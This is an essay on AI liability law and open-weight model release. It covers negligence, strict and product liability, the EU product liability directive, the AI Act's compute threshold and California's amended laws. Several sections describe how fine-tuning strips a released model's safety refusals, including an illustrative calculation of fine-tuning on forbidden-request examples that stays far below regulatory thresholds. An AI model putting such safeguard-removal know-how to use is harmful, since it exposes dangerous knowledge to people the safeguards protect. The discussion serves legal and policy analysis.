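# Can control-based AI liability survive once model weights are openly released?

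## What control means in liability law, and what releasing weights changes

Many liability rules make whoever controlled a risk pay for the injuries it causes, such as the driver of a car, the keeper of a dog or the firm that made a kettle. These rules fit an artificial intelligence (AI) model reasonably well while its developer runs it on its own computers and customers use it through an app. They fit much less well once the developer publishes the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If an altered copy later helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the developer, the person who altered the copy and the person who ran it each controlled something at different times, and courts and legislatures have to decide whose control makes them liable.

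### The basic doctrines

Most of the relevant law is tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful or injurious acts. Its most general claim is negligence, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash. The claimant must prove that the motorist owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm. A later person's wrongful act can break that link, and is then called a superseding cause. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024),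 in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the modern trend among American courts is not to hold the first defendant liable when the later misuse was unforeseeable.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm regardless of how much care they took. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a person, however good the cage was. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are slow to add to it. Courts also usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this basis for a dangerous object that has left its control and possession. Taken literally, that practice would exempt any developer that publishes weights from this form of strict liability.

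Product liability covers injuries caused by defective products, such as a burn from a kettle whose handle snaps off. The buyer must show that a commercial seller sold the kettle, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the burn, but need not show that anyone at the factory was careless. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person. In practice, courts mix strict liability with tests that resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state. As of 2024, few American courts had decided whether software counts as a product, and those that had most often said it did not unless it came inside a physical object.

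Joint and several liability applies when more than one person is legally responsible for the same harm. If two careless drivers collide, one car hits a pedestrian, and one driver has no insurance or savings, the pedestrian may collect the whole loss from the other driver. According to IRMI's *Joint and Several Liability*, an insurance reference entry, nobody may collect twice, and only some American states apply the rule. The rule also doesn't make anyone a defendant who isn't already liable, because, as the Law Commission of Ontario points out, it applies only after the claimant has proved a wrong against each person who is to pay.

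### Why the person in control pays

The economic argument for tying liability to control goes back to the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi and his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks as the most important work of tort theory in fifty years. Calabresi wanted tort law to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the costs of injuries, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, summarises his proposal as replacing inquiries into fault with simpler strict rules aimed at the "cheapest cost avoider" (also called the "least-cost avoider"), the party who can avoid the accident at the lowest cost.

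Suppose a flaw in a machine will cause $100,000 of injuries. The maker can remove the flaw for $5,000, while the buyers would have to spend $40,000 in total to guard against it. If the maker has to pay for the injuries, it will spend $5,000 to avoid paying $100,000. If the buyers bear the loss, they will at best spend $40,000 for the same result. More likely, they will not know about the flaw and will get hurt. The party that controls a risk can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because it knows the most about the risk and can act without asking anyone.

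The party in control can usually prevent an accident at the lowest cost, but not always. Calabresi's argument is about the cost of prevention, so it does not require the cheapest avoider to be in control when the accident happens. The maker in the example had shipped the machine long before then.

The best-known attempt to base AI liability on control is *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the European Commission. Among the people who might fairly bear a loss, the report lists those who controlled the risk and, separately, the cheapest cost avoiders or cheapest takers of insurance. For strict liability, though, it chooses control as the basis and says liability should fall on the "operator", the person who controls the risk of running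 the technology and benefits from running it.

The experts admitted that control is "a variable concept". It can range from just switching a system on to setting a vehicle's destination or choosing a robot's next task. The more autonomous the system, the less anyone controls the details, and the company that keeps updating the software may influence the risk more than the person who presses start. In their example of a privately owned self-driving car, the owner is the "frontend operator", who decides when and where it goes. The "backend operator" is the manufacturer or another company that supplies navigation, updates the maps and software, and decides when the car needs maintenance. Strict liability would fall on whichever operator has more control over the risk. The group thought this would very often be the frontend operator, but suggested that for highly automated cars a legislature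 could assign liability to the company that runs the system.

Under a parallel rule, producers would remain strictly liable for defects that appear after sale for as long as they controlled updates and upgrades. The EU's later product liability directive defines the manufacturer's control similarly.

The proposed strict liability rule was narrower than is often assumed. The group mainly had in mind things that move through public places and can do serious damage, such as vehicles and drones, and it doubted that smart home appliances would qualify. A language model on somebody's laptop fits the rule even less well. For technology outside the rule, the group relied on duties of care. Operators must choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it, and producers must keep monitoring a product after putting it into circulation.

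### Three kinds of control

The two operators of the self-driving car hold different powers. The owner has control over use, the power to decide what a particular copy of a system is connected to and asked to do. The company behind the car has continuing control, the power to monitor, update, restrict or withdraw the system after it is in use. Control over release comes before both. It is the power to decide whether, when and in what form to publish the system. It matters little in the car example, because the company remains involved as the backend operator, but it has to be considered for AI models because of what weights are.

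A model's weights begin as more or less random numbers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how training adjusts them. A program feeds the model part of a sentence, such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's output with the actual next word, and changes the weights so that the model will do slightly better next time. After enough repetitions on enough text, the model predicts well. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can make the model better at legal questions or, in an example from *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), make it write lyrics in the style of Stephen Sondheim. Developers also use it to train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons.

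Safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harm therefore sit in two places. Trained refusals are part of the weights, while filters, identity checks and monitoring for suspicious requests run on the provider's computers. Anyone who downloads published weights gets the refusals, which further fine-tuning can change, but not the other safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the safeguards on released models relatively easy to remove.

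"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though companies often use them interchangeably. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model also comes with its other essential components, such as code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must publish and whether any restriction on use is compatible with the label. Meta's Llama 3.2 is open-weight but not open-source by the usual software definition. Nobel and colleagues point out that its licence excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids certain uses, and that Meta did not release the training data.

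That difference matters a good deal for legal exemptions and much less for control. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a person with a copy on a private machine can ignore it, so the developer loses continuing control once the weights are released, whatever the licence says.

The missing data does matter in another way, because someone with only the weights can adjust the model but cannot retrain it from the beginning or change its design. Nobel and colleagues conclude that whoever built the model remains responsible for flaws rooted in its architecture or training data. So even a modifier (anyone who changes a released model) with complete freedom over a copy lacks some of the power to make it safe. Only the developer had that power, which was most useful before release.

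### What the developer can still do

Lawyers and computer scientists describe similarly what changes when weights are released. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open-weight models are distinctive partly because developers cannot take back access or monitor use. Ramakrishnan compares open-weight models with hosted models, which stay on the provider's computers.

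| The developer wants to | Hosted model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Can scan requests and look for suspicious patterns | Sees nothing by default; companies that run the model for customers may agree to help, but private copies stay out of sight |
| Update the model | Can change the version that customers reach | Can publish a new version, which nobody has to install |
| Ban a user | Can suspend the account and cut off any fine-tuned version made through the service | Can complain of a broken licence, but cannot stop the copy from running |
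| Withdraw the model | Can switch off access | Can ask download sites to remove it; existing copies survive and people can share them directly |
| Fix a flaw found later | Can retrain the model, add a filter or direct users at risk to help | Can warn people and offer a corrected version; flawed copies keep working |

Ramakrishnan writes that developers keep no control over weights after release. Judging from the table, they seem to keep a little. A developer can still work with download sites and with companies that rent out computing power for open models, which may have some effect on ordinary commercial users. But these measures depend on other people's cooperation and work least well against someone who is hiding. Developers' control over hosted models is greater but still imperfect. Ramakrishnan calls the protections on these models "decidedly imperfect" and cites the UK AI Security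 Institute, a government testing body, which found weaknesses in every system it examined.

The loss of control affects accidents as well as crimes. Suppose a developer learns that its model sometimes encourages suicidal users. If it hosts the model, it can retrain it, watch for the problem and steer those users towards help, but once the model is released it can do this only for copies that people choose to replace. A releasing developer (the organisation that trained the model and published its weights) can also hardly perform the duty described by the Expert Group to monitor a product after putting it into circulation.

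Releasing weights also changes who controls a model's use. The provider of a hosted model shares that control with the customer, because it can refuse certain tasks and limit what the model connects to. After release, whoever runs a copy decides alone what tasks it performs and what it connects to.

Yet the developer decides whether to publish the weights, and until then it can still test the model, delay its release, publish a weaker version or publish nothing. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Buytaert, who founded the open-source project Drupal and favours open weights, accepts that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. Buytaert would spread responsibility among developers, download sites, product builders and users according to what each decided. The essay draws a comparison with bars, which in many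 American states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, even though they control only the serving of the drink and not the driving.

The comparison makes the law look a little better suited to open release than it is, because the barman can see that the customer is drunk, whereas a developer may not know what it is releasing. Ramakrishnan notes that modest fine-tuning, or extra software around a model, can considerably raise its performance on a task, and that the most effective methods may become apparent only after release. The developer has complete control over release until it happens, but uses that control only once and with partial knowledge.

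### Which control should liability follow?

If liability follows continuing control, a developer that releases its model's weights stops being liable on the day of publication, and nobody else becomes liable, since nobody can recall the copies. Companies would also have an odd incentive to give up the power to repair their models, since doing so would free them of liability.

If liability follows control over use, it falls on the modifier or on the deployer, the person or company that uses the model in a product or service. That seems fair when they chose the harmful task. It is less convincing when the harm came from a flaw they could neither see nor repair, and the victim gets nothing if the liable party is anonymous or cannot pay.

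If liability follows control over release, the developer answers for its decision, perhaps years earlier, to release a model that strangers have since changed. Calabresi's test neither rules this out nor requires it. The result depends on how cheaply the developer could have prevented the harm before publishing, compared with everyone who handled the model afterwards.

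## The view that liability passes to whoever modifies or deploys the model

Some lawyers and open-source advocates think liability should follow control over how a model is used. They argue that the developer's part is largely over once it has published the weights, and that whoever modifies or deploys the model should answer for what happens next. This view is appealing for ordinary business accidents, such as a hypothetical one in Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025). An assistant answers technicians' questions by searching a company's maintenance documents, but the documents are out of date and the answers put workers in danger. The model's developer has never seen the documents and may not know that the company exists. Whoever built the assistant chose the documents and could easily have checked them.

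Under Calabresi's test, the builder should clearly be liable here. The developer could only address the next outdated manual by no longer publishing models, so making the developer pay would improve safety very little.

### What each party controls

Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* turns this intuition into a general rule. Buytaert argues that open weights "unbundle" control, dividing it among several parties. The developer decides about training, testing, documentation and release. A repository such as Hugging Face, where people download models, decides what to show about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files and who gets access. Product builders decide what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

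This view places much of the liability on product builders because a model by itself only produces output. A command that would wipe a database runs only if the surrounding software has permission to run it and the database accepts it. If the model proposes deleting an article from a website, the site's software determines whether the deletion goes through and whether anyone can undo it. A builder who sets permissions sensibly can limit the harm from the model's mistakes.

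This argument is good for systems that take actions but weaker for systems that provide information. If a model explains to someone how to make a poison, no permission setting can stop that person from using the explanation to cause harm.

Buytaert's precedent is Drupal, the open-source software for building websites. If a site owner uses Drupal to run a fraud, the owner is responsible, not the Drupal project. The project is still responsible for what it controls. When someone privately reports a security hole, its security team keeps the report quiet until it can publish a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade. This works because most site owners want the fix. Someone who has stripped the refusals out of a model does not want them back, so an equivalent notice from a model developer would work only on people who had not removed them.

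Buytaert does not exempt developers entirely. Buytaert would let governments block a release, but only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but thought one would eventually appear. This test is for bans, so it does not help a court divide damages for one injury among four parties who each had some control.

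### Making modifiers answer

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examined what it would take to impose duties on modifiers. The paper, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, uses "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes another organisation's model, including by building software around it. There are many such developers. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models at the time of writing, many of them apparently altered versions of others.

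Their paper contains some of the best support for holding modifiers liable. A developer is unlikely to foresee every change that strangers will make, while a modifier working in one field may readily foresee its dangers. Modifiers who hold the weights may also be better placed to find and fix problems than those who fine-tune a hosted model through its provider's service. But modifiers do not always know how they have changed a model. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's refusals. A small firm that teaches a model to write invoices could therefore sell a less safe model without having touched anything that looked like a safeguard.

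One of three policy options is for governments to regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to register, test the altered model, or add new safeguards where they have changed the old ones. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification, but it would have to police a huge and varied population of modifiers. The costs of compliance would fall hardest on start-ups, and some modifiers would lack the information about the original model that they need to comply.

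Alternatively, governments could make the original developer guard against risky modifications. The developer would have to test in advance how changes might raise the risk, vet its customers, limit how much fine-tuning they do and cut off those who break the rules. This keeps the number of regulated firms small, but it also gives developers a reason to forbid modification or monitor everybody closely. A developer might also evade the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. Once the weights are released, a developer could rely on little beyond its advance testing and the terms of the licence.

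The remaining policy is to clarify tort law or publish voluntary guidance instead of passing new regulation. Tort law can deal with dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about, and it costs nothing until someone suffers harm. But claimants struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, and courts develop doctrine slowly.

Williams and colleagues combine these approaches. They want guidance now, duties on developers once regulation of developers begins, and duties on modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification. So they do not think responsibility simply passes downstream. They reached that conclusion for models in general, though, and the developer duties they favour are weakest for open models.

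Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, places more responsibility on the modifier. Zhang argues that existing law treats fine-tuning as an ordinary act of use, even though it changes what a model will do and how risky it is. Zhang calls this change "capability reconfiguration" and proposes a separate form of liability for it, based on the fine-tuner's ability to control the result. The fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for its data, disclose risks and keep records. Courts would apply an objective test of whether an expansion of the model's capabilities was foreseeable. The invoice firm could not then simply plead ignorance, which helps victims but is a little hard on small businesses unless somebody publishes affordable tests for them to run.

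All of these schemes need a way to tell the modifier's mistakes from the developer's. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same requests through both versions. If the original behaves well under standard tests, it is reasonable to blame the modification. Open release makes this easier because anyone can get the original and run the comparison. The method would work well in another of their examples, where a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because the fine-tuning data happened to contain several news reports of similar accusations.

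Comparing the altered model with the original works badly when the modifier has stripped out safeguards. Suppose the original refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the altered copy complies. The comparison puts all the blame on the modifier, even though the developer gave the model the chemistry knowledge in training and chose to publish it with a safeguard that could be removed.

### A control test in force: the EU's product liability directive

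The European Union wrote a version of the control principle into law in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. As in American product liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sums up the directive's principle as "Liability follows control". The EU could have applied that principle to users instead. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of AI systems, much as the Expert Group had a year earlier. After some internal dispute, the European Commission decided to update manufacturers' liability and drop the operator rule. Wagner thinks this was right, because digital technology moves control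 from the user to the manufacturer, as when a driver becomes a passenger in a self-driving car. Open release moves control in the opposite direction. Many of the difficulties below come from applying rules for connected products to a file that anyone can copy.

Suppose a company called Alder publishes a model's weights as part of its business, so the directive's exclusion for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not apply. Another company, Birch, fine-tunes the model and sells it as a health app, and the app recommends a dangerous dose to a patient.

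Article 4 defines "manufacturer's control" in two parts. Alder has control over a modification, a component or an update if it carries out the work itself or "authorises or consents to" someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through a third party. Alder cannot change Birch's copy, but it can put corrected weights on its website, and on a literal reading that may be enough. Recital 19, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, supports this reading by stating that a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer "retains the ability to supply software updates". That is hardly control in the ordinary sense, since Alder cannot make anyone install an update.

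The definition matters first for timing. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product was defective looks at when it went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, when that control ended. If Alder's control ended on release day, the court asks what safety people could expect that day. If Alder kept control because it could still publish updates, the court may apply the expectations of a later year, when people know more about how such models fail. The existence of a better model would not by itself make the old one defective.

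Control also limits Alder's defences under Article 11. Normally a manufacturer escapes liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Alder loses that defence if the defect lies in something still within its control, such as a software update, a missing update "necessary to maintain safety", or a substantial modification. Suppose Alder learns that its model confuses two drugs. It may be liable if it publishes no correction, but recital 51 protects it if it publishes one and users ignore it, because installation was beyond its control. The same recital says that the directive creates no duty to provide updates. Wagner finds this mysterious, since a manufacturer that is liable for failing to update has such a duty in effect.

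The rule might do some good for open models by encouraging developers to keep publishing fixes after release. But correcting the original model would not repair Birch's app unless Birch downloaded the new weights and fine-tuned them again.

Under Article 8, which covers Birch, anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then markets it counts as its manufacturer, with the same no-fault liability. Birch can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. That defence suits a refurbished car, where the brakes and the paint are separate. Fine-tuning can shift weights throughout a model, so Birch would probably need something like the side-by-side comparison that Hacker and Holweg propose to prove this.

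Where product safety rules set no threshold, Article 4 treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A careful developer of an open model will foresee that people may fine-tune away its refusals, and will record this in the risk assessment. Read literally, the definition then excludes that modification, so the person who removed the refusals does not become a manufacturer. Recital 39 does not require the change to be unforeseen and would count any change to the product's risk profile. Wagner likewise argues that any modification affecting the safety features of at least part of a product should count. That result is more sensible, but it is not easy to derive from the text of Article 4.

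The directive also does not "pass" liability from Alder to Birch, but makes Birch a possible defendant alongside Alder. Alder stays liable for defects that were already in the weights when it published them. Under Article 13, a third party's act that contributed to the damage does not reduce that liability, and under Article 12 the patient can collect the whole loss from either company.

The directive also doesn't cover some of the people whom supporters of the view most want to hold liable. A modifier counts as a manufacturer only if they supply the product or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. In Wagner's example, a pickup truck owner who turns the truck into a sports car at weekends and sells it is liable only under national law, whereas a professional tuner is liable under the directive. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the result for fun is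 in the same position as the truck owner. The directive also covers only losses suffered by natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If a criminal uses an altered model to attack a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital would have none for its wiped records.

### Does an open licence count as consent?

Birch becomes the manufacturer of the altered model only if its modification was outside Alder's control, and Alder has control over modifications that it "authorises or consents to". Alder authorised modification, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it published the model under a licence that lets anyone modify it. Article 4 does not require the manufacturer to know who is making the change or what the change is.

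A great deal turns on the answer. The table assumes that Birch's modification was substantial and caused the defect.

| | If the licence counts as consent | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Is Birch the manufacturer of the altered model under Article 8(2)? | No, because the change was within Alder's control | Yes |
| Can Alder argue that the defect arose after release? | No | Yes, unless the real problem was a missing update |
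| Who is likely to owe the patient compensation? | Alder, and Birch as maker of the app | Birch |

Birch faces liability either way, because it developed the app and so is the app's manufacturer, whatever its position on the underlying model. Alder's liability depends on whether the licence counts as consent. If it does, Alder is liable without fault for mistakes made by companies it doesn't know, and the more freedom the licence grants, the more Alder may have to pay. Alder might protect itself by adding a sentence to the licence forbidding dangerous modifications. That sentence would stop hardly anyone, so Alder's liability would depend on how it drafted the licence rather than on how much control it had over the model.

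Alder's best textual argument comes from recital 18. It says that a manufacturer does not consent to the integration or inter-connection of another product "merely by providing for the technical possibility", by recommending certain brands or by failing to prohibit it. This supports the general idea that being permissive is different from consenting. But the recital covers only integration and inter-connection, not modification. An open licence also does more than fail to prohibit modification, because it grants written permission.

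The recitals' examples of consent help Alder more. In one, a maker of smart home appliances lets another company supply updates for them. In another, a manufacturer presents its television as including a video app, although the buyer has to download the app from someone else's website. Each manufacturer has either agreed to a particular company's involvement or presented that company's work as part of its own product. Wagner gives a similar example of large car makers and their associated tuning firms.

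Wagner's analysis can support either side. Article 4 covers any modification that the manufacturer authorises, while Article 11 removes the defence only for substantial modifications. Wagner would resolve the conflict by applying the broader wording, so that manufacturers are liable for every modification they authorised or consented to. If a licence is consent, this reading widens Alder's exposure further. But Wagner also explains the whole scheme by control over the risk, and states the rule for suppliers of connected services as "No control, no liability". That reasoning would favour Alder, because a blanket licence gives it no say in what Birch does.

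The narrower reading seems better. Under it, a manufacturer consents only if it agrees to a particular modification or modifier in a way that gives it some influence over the work. Alder would consent if it named Birch an official partner or helped with the fine-tuning, but not if Birch merely downloaded the weights. This reading fits the examples and the directive's purpose. But a court would have to read into the rule on modifications a limit that the legislators spelled out only for integration, so a developer would be unwise to count on it. Member states cannot settle the matter with their own wording, because Article 3 forbids them to depart from the directive's level of protection, so the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

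That could take years. A directive works through national legislation, which was due by 9 December 2026, and many governments were late. About a third of member states had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria was further behind. Public consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot normally sue a private company under the directive alone and must rely on older law. Even where the new law is in place, it covers only products marketed from 9 December, so Wolf Theiss expects clarifying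 judgments to take some time (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

### When a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's other relevant law, the AI Act, regulates safety in advance and does not itself provide for compensation. It imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable models, testing it for serious risks. A modifier can also become a provider, because under the Act fine-tuning may produce a new model. Whether it does depends on how much fine-tuning was done.

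The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest, as a rough guide, that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few modifiers come near that threshold. Williams and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, noted that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to fall within the rules, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training.

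Removing safeguards can take far less computing power than that 1%. The computing power needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text it processes. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a modifier then fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of answering forbidden requests, each about 1,000 tokens long. The modifier has used 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the original amount, and would have to process 5 trillion to reach the Commission's threshold. Changing the model's instructions or connecting it to other software involves no training, so neither counts toward the threshold.

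A compute threshold makes some sense as a way to find people who are in effect building a new model, but it is a poor way to find dangerous changes. Refusals are added late in training and are shallow, so removing them takes little compute and exposes knowledge the model already has. Compute is an unreliable guide even to gains in ability. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on improvements to finished models that take little compute, most of which raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

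Hacker and Holweg would therefore combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. They would have businesses apply this one test under both laws, instead of a separate test for each, so that a modifier who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the product liability directive.

Their combined test is better than the Commission's figure, but the case for using one boundary in both laws is less clear. Duties that apply in advance need a boundary that a small firm can check before it starts work, while a court dealing with an actual injury can use a vaguer test because it knows what went wrong. Using one boundary would also be risky if governments adopted it without the risk assessment. The directive's own risk-based definition of a substantial modification applies only where product safety rules "lay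 down no threshold". If courts accepted the one-third figure as such a threshold, Birch could ruin a model's safeguards for a few hundred euros of computing without counting as the altered model's manufacturer. Courts would have good grounds to reject the figure, since it comes from non-binding guidelines and was meant to identify providers, not dangerous products.

Williams and colleagues propose a more direct solution, which is that if governments regulate modifiers, the rules should cover anyone who knowingly and significantly alters a regulated model's safeguards, however little computing power they use. The rules could exempt modifiers if the original developer has shown that the model is safe enough without its safeguards. Modifiers covered by the rules would have to register and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that they have dealt with it, for instance by confining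 the model to a restricted environment. Someone who strips a model's safeguards to commit crimes is unlikely to register, but the rule would give regulators grounds to act against people who openly publish stripped models for others to use, whom the Commission's threshold does not cover.

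## The view that open release should be exempt

Even if modifiers are held liable, the original developer may still be sued alongside them. Supporters of an exemption want to protect open developers from such suits. Some would exempt open release altogether, while others object only to duties that nobody can perform once the weights are public.

### The case for an exemption

Suppose four volunteers fine-tune a small model to translate a minority language and post the weights online for free. A clinic they have never heard of starts using it, the model mistranslates an allergy warning, and a patient is badly hurt. A company selling translation software could have raised its price to cover that risk, bought insurance, or refused to sell to clinics. The volunteers have no income to pay for insurance, and an insurer would struggle to price a policy without knowing who will download the model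 or why. If they might lose their houses, sensible volunteers will keep the model to themselves, and speakers of the language will go without a tool that no company would build.

Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models that the governor vetoed in 2024, stressed this argument. Miller (2024), in *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products*, reported complaints that the bill put unreasonable liability on people who seek no profit and cannot control what others do with their work. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), published by the research lab Answer.AI, added that reporting and shutdown duties most burden developers without legal teams. It also warned that frightened developers would publish less, making safety problems harder for outsiders to find.

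The volunteers are a sympathetic example, but they are not a typical source of powerful models, because training one from scratch costs far more than a volunteer group can raise. Companies therefore publish most of the capable open models, and volunteers mainly adapt them.

Companies rely more on the argument that openness benefits everybody else. In summer 2026 the Trump administration was considering banning or limiting open-weight models, and many of the best ones were Chinese. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations responded with a public letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article on the technology policy site Techdirt, that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. The signatories argued that open weights create competition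 among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications. They said open weights also let customers keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. They added that open models contribute to security, and asked governments to address genuine risks through targeted measures.

Some of the signatories would profit from this, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft rents out computing power. That does not make them wrong about competition. The US Federal Trade Commission had already concluded, in a passage quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason, that open weights could reduce costs and increase consumer choice.

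The claims about research and security draw a good deal on the history of open-source software, but Nobel and colleagues think only part of that history applies to open-weight models. Outsiders can attack an open-weight model and check it for bias more thoroughly than they can a hosted one, and they can publish what they find. But someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model often cannot trace its cause without the training data, whereas a programmer who finds a bug in Linux, the open-source operating system, can usually work out the cause and submit a fix.

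Even if all the benefits are real, they are a stronger argument against a ban than against liability. A ban would eliminate the benefits, whereas liability makes the developer pay for some of the harm and deters release only if the expected damages are too high. They may not be too high for a company the size of Microsoft, but much smaller damages would deter the volunteers.

### Rules written for companies that keep control

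A narrower argument is that legislators tend to imagine one company that builds a product, distributes it and supervises its use. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers persuaded California to change a law drafted on that assumption. Slater would match each duty to what a person knows and controls, and does not think that being open should exempt anyone from regulation.

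The law was the Digital Age Assurance Act, which California passed in 2025 as AB 1043. From January 2027 it requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this easily, but some volunteer-maintained versions of Linux have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to somebody else's system.

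California amended the law in September 2026 through AB 1856. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application on terms that let people copy it, change it and pass it on. It also excludes components not offered to consumers as separate applications. Colorado took a similar approach, according to Slater.

The amendment solves the volunteers' problem, but it is broader than Slater's principle because it applies based on the licence, regardless of control. A large manufacturer could sell laptops with an open-source operating system, run the customer accounts itself, and apparently still be exempt, although it could ask for a birth date as easily as Apple can.

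California handled AI models differently. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), passed as SB 942, requires developers of systems that generate images, video or audio to embed a hidden mark identifying the system that made the content. Under the original text, a developer who learned that a licensee had disabled the marking had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

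The code-sharing site GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected jointly. Open-source licences are meant to be permanent, because nobody would build on code that its author could take back. The four proposed that developers should only have to tell downstream users about good practice, and pointed out that the Act already covers anyone who modifies and deploys a system.

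The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, rejected this argument. It argued that the companies were deliberately misunderstanding open-source licences, and that none of them released a complete generative system under such a licence anyway. It also noted that the GPL, the best-known strict licence, already allows for conflicts with other laws. But the GPL does so by requiring anyone who cannot obey both the licence and the law to stop distributing the software. The companies had a point about revocation, at least, because the GPL does not give the original developer a general power to cancel other people's rights whenever a statute demands it.

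The legislature largely accepted it. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, replaced compulsory revocation with a sequence of notices, described in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A developer must tell licensees about their duties under the Act. If it knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to either revoke the license or send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If no satisfactory report arrives, the developer informs the state's Attorney General. The developer has no duty to monitor or investigate anyone.

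This suits open release much better than the old rule, because a developer can still send an email after losing all continuing control. It also won't reach many people, since most people who download weights can't be identified.

SB 1000 also made matters harder for small open projects. The original Act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but the new one applies to any system publicly accessible in California. A hobbyist who publishes an image model must now, as far as technically feasible, embed marks that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Anyone with the weights may be able to disable the marking, so much depends on what courts consider feasible. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a further rule that takes effect in January 2027. Websites that offer weights for download may not knowingly supply systems that lack the required disclosures, even for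 free. The volunteers' translation model is unaffected because the Act does not cover text, but a similar group publishing an image model would have to comply.

Neither California amendment concerns compensation. Public officials enforce both laws by seeking civil penalties, and an exemption from those penalties would not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

### How the exemptions differ

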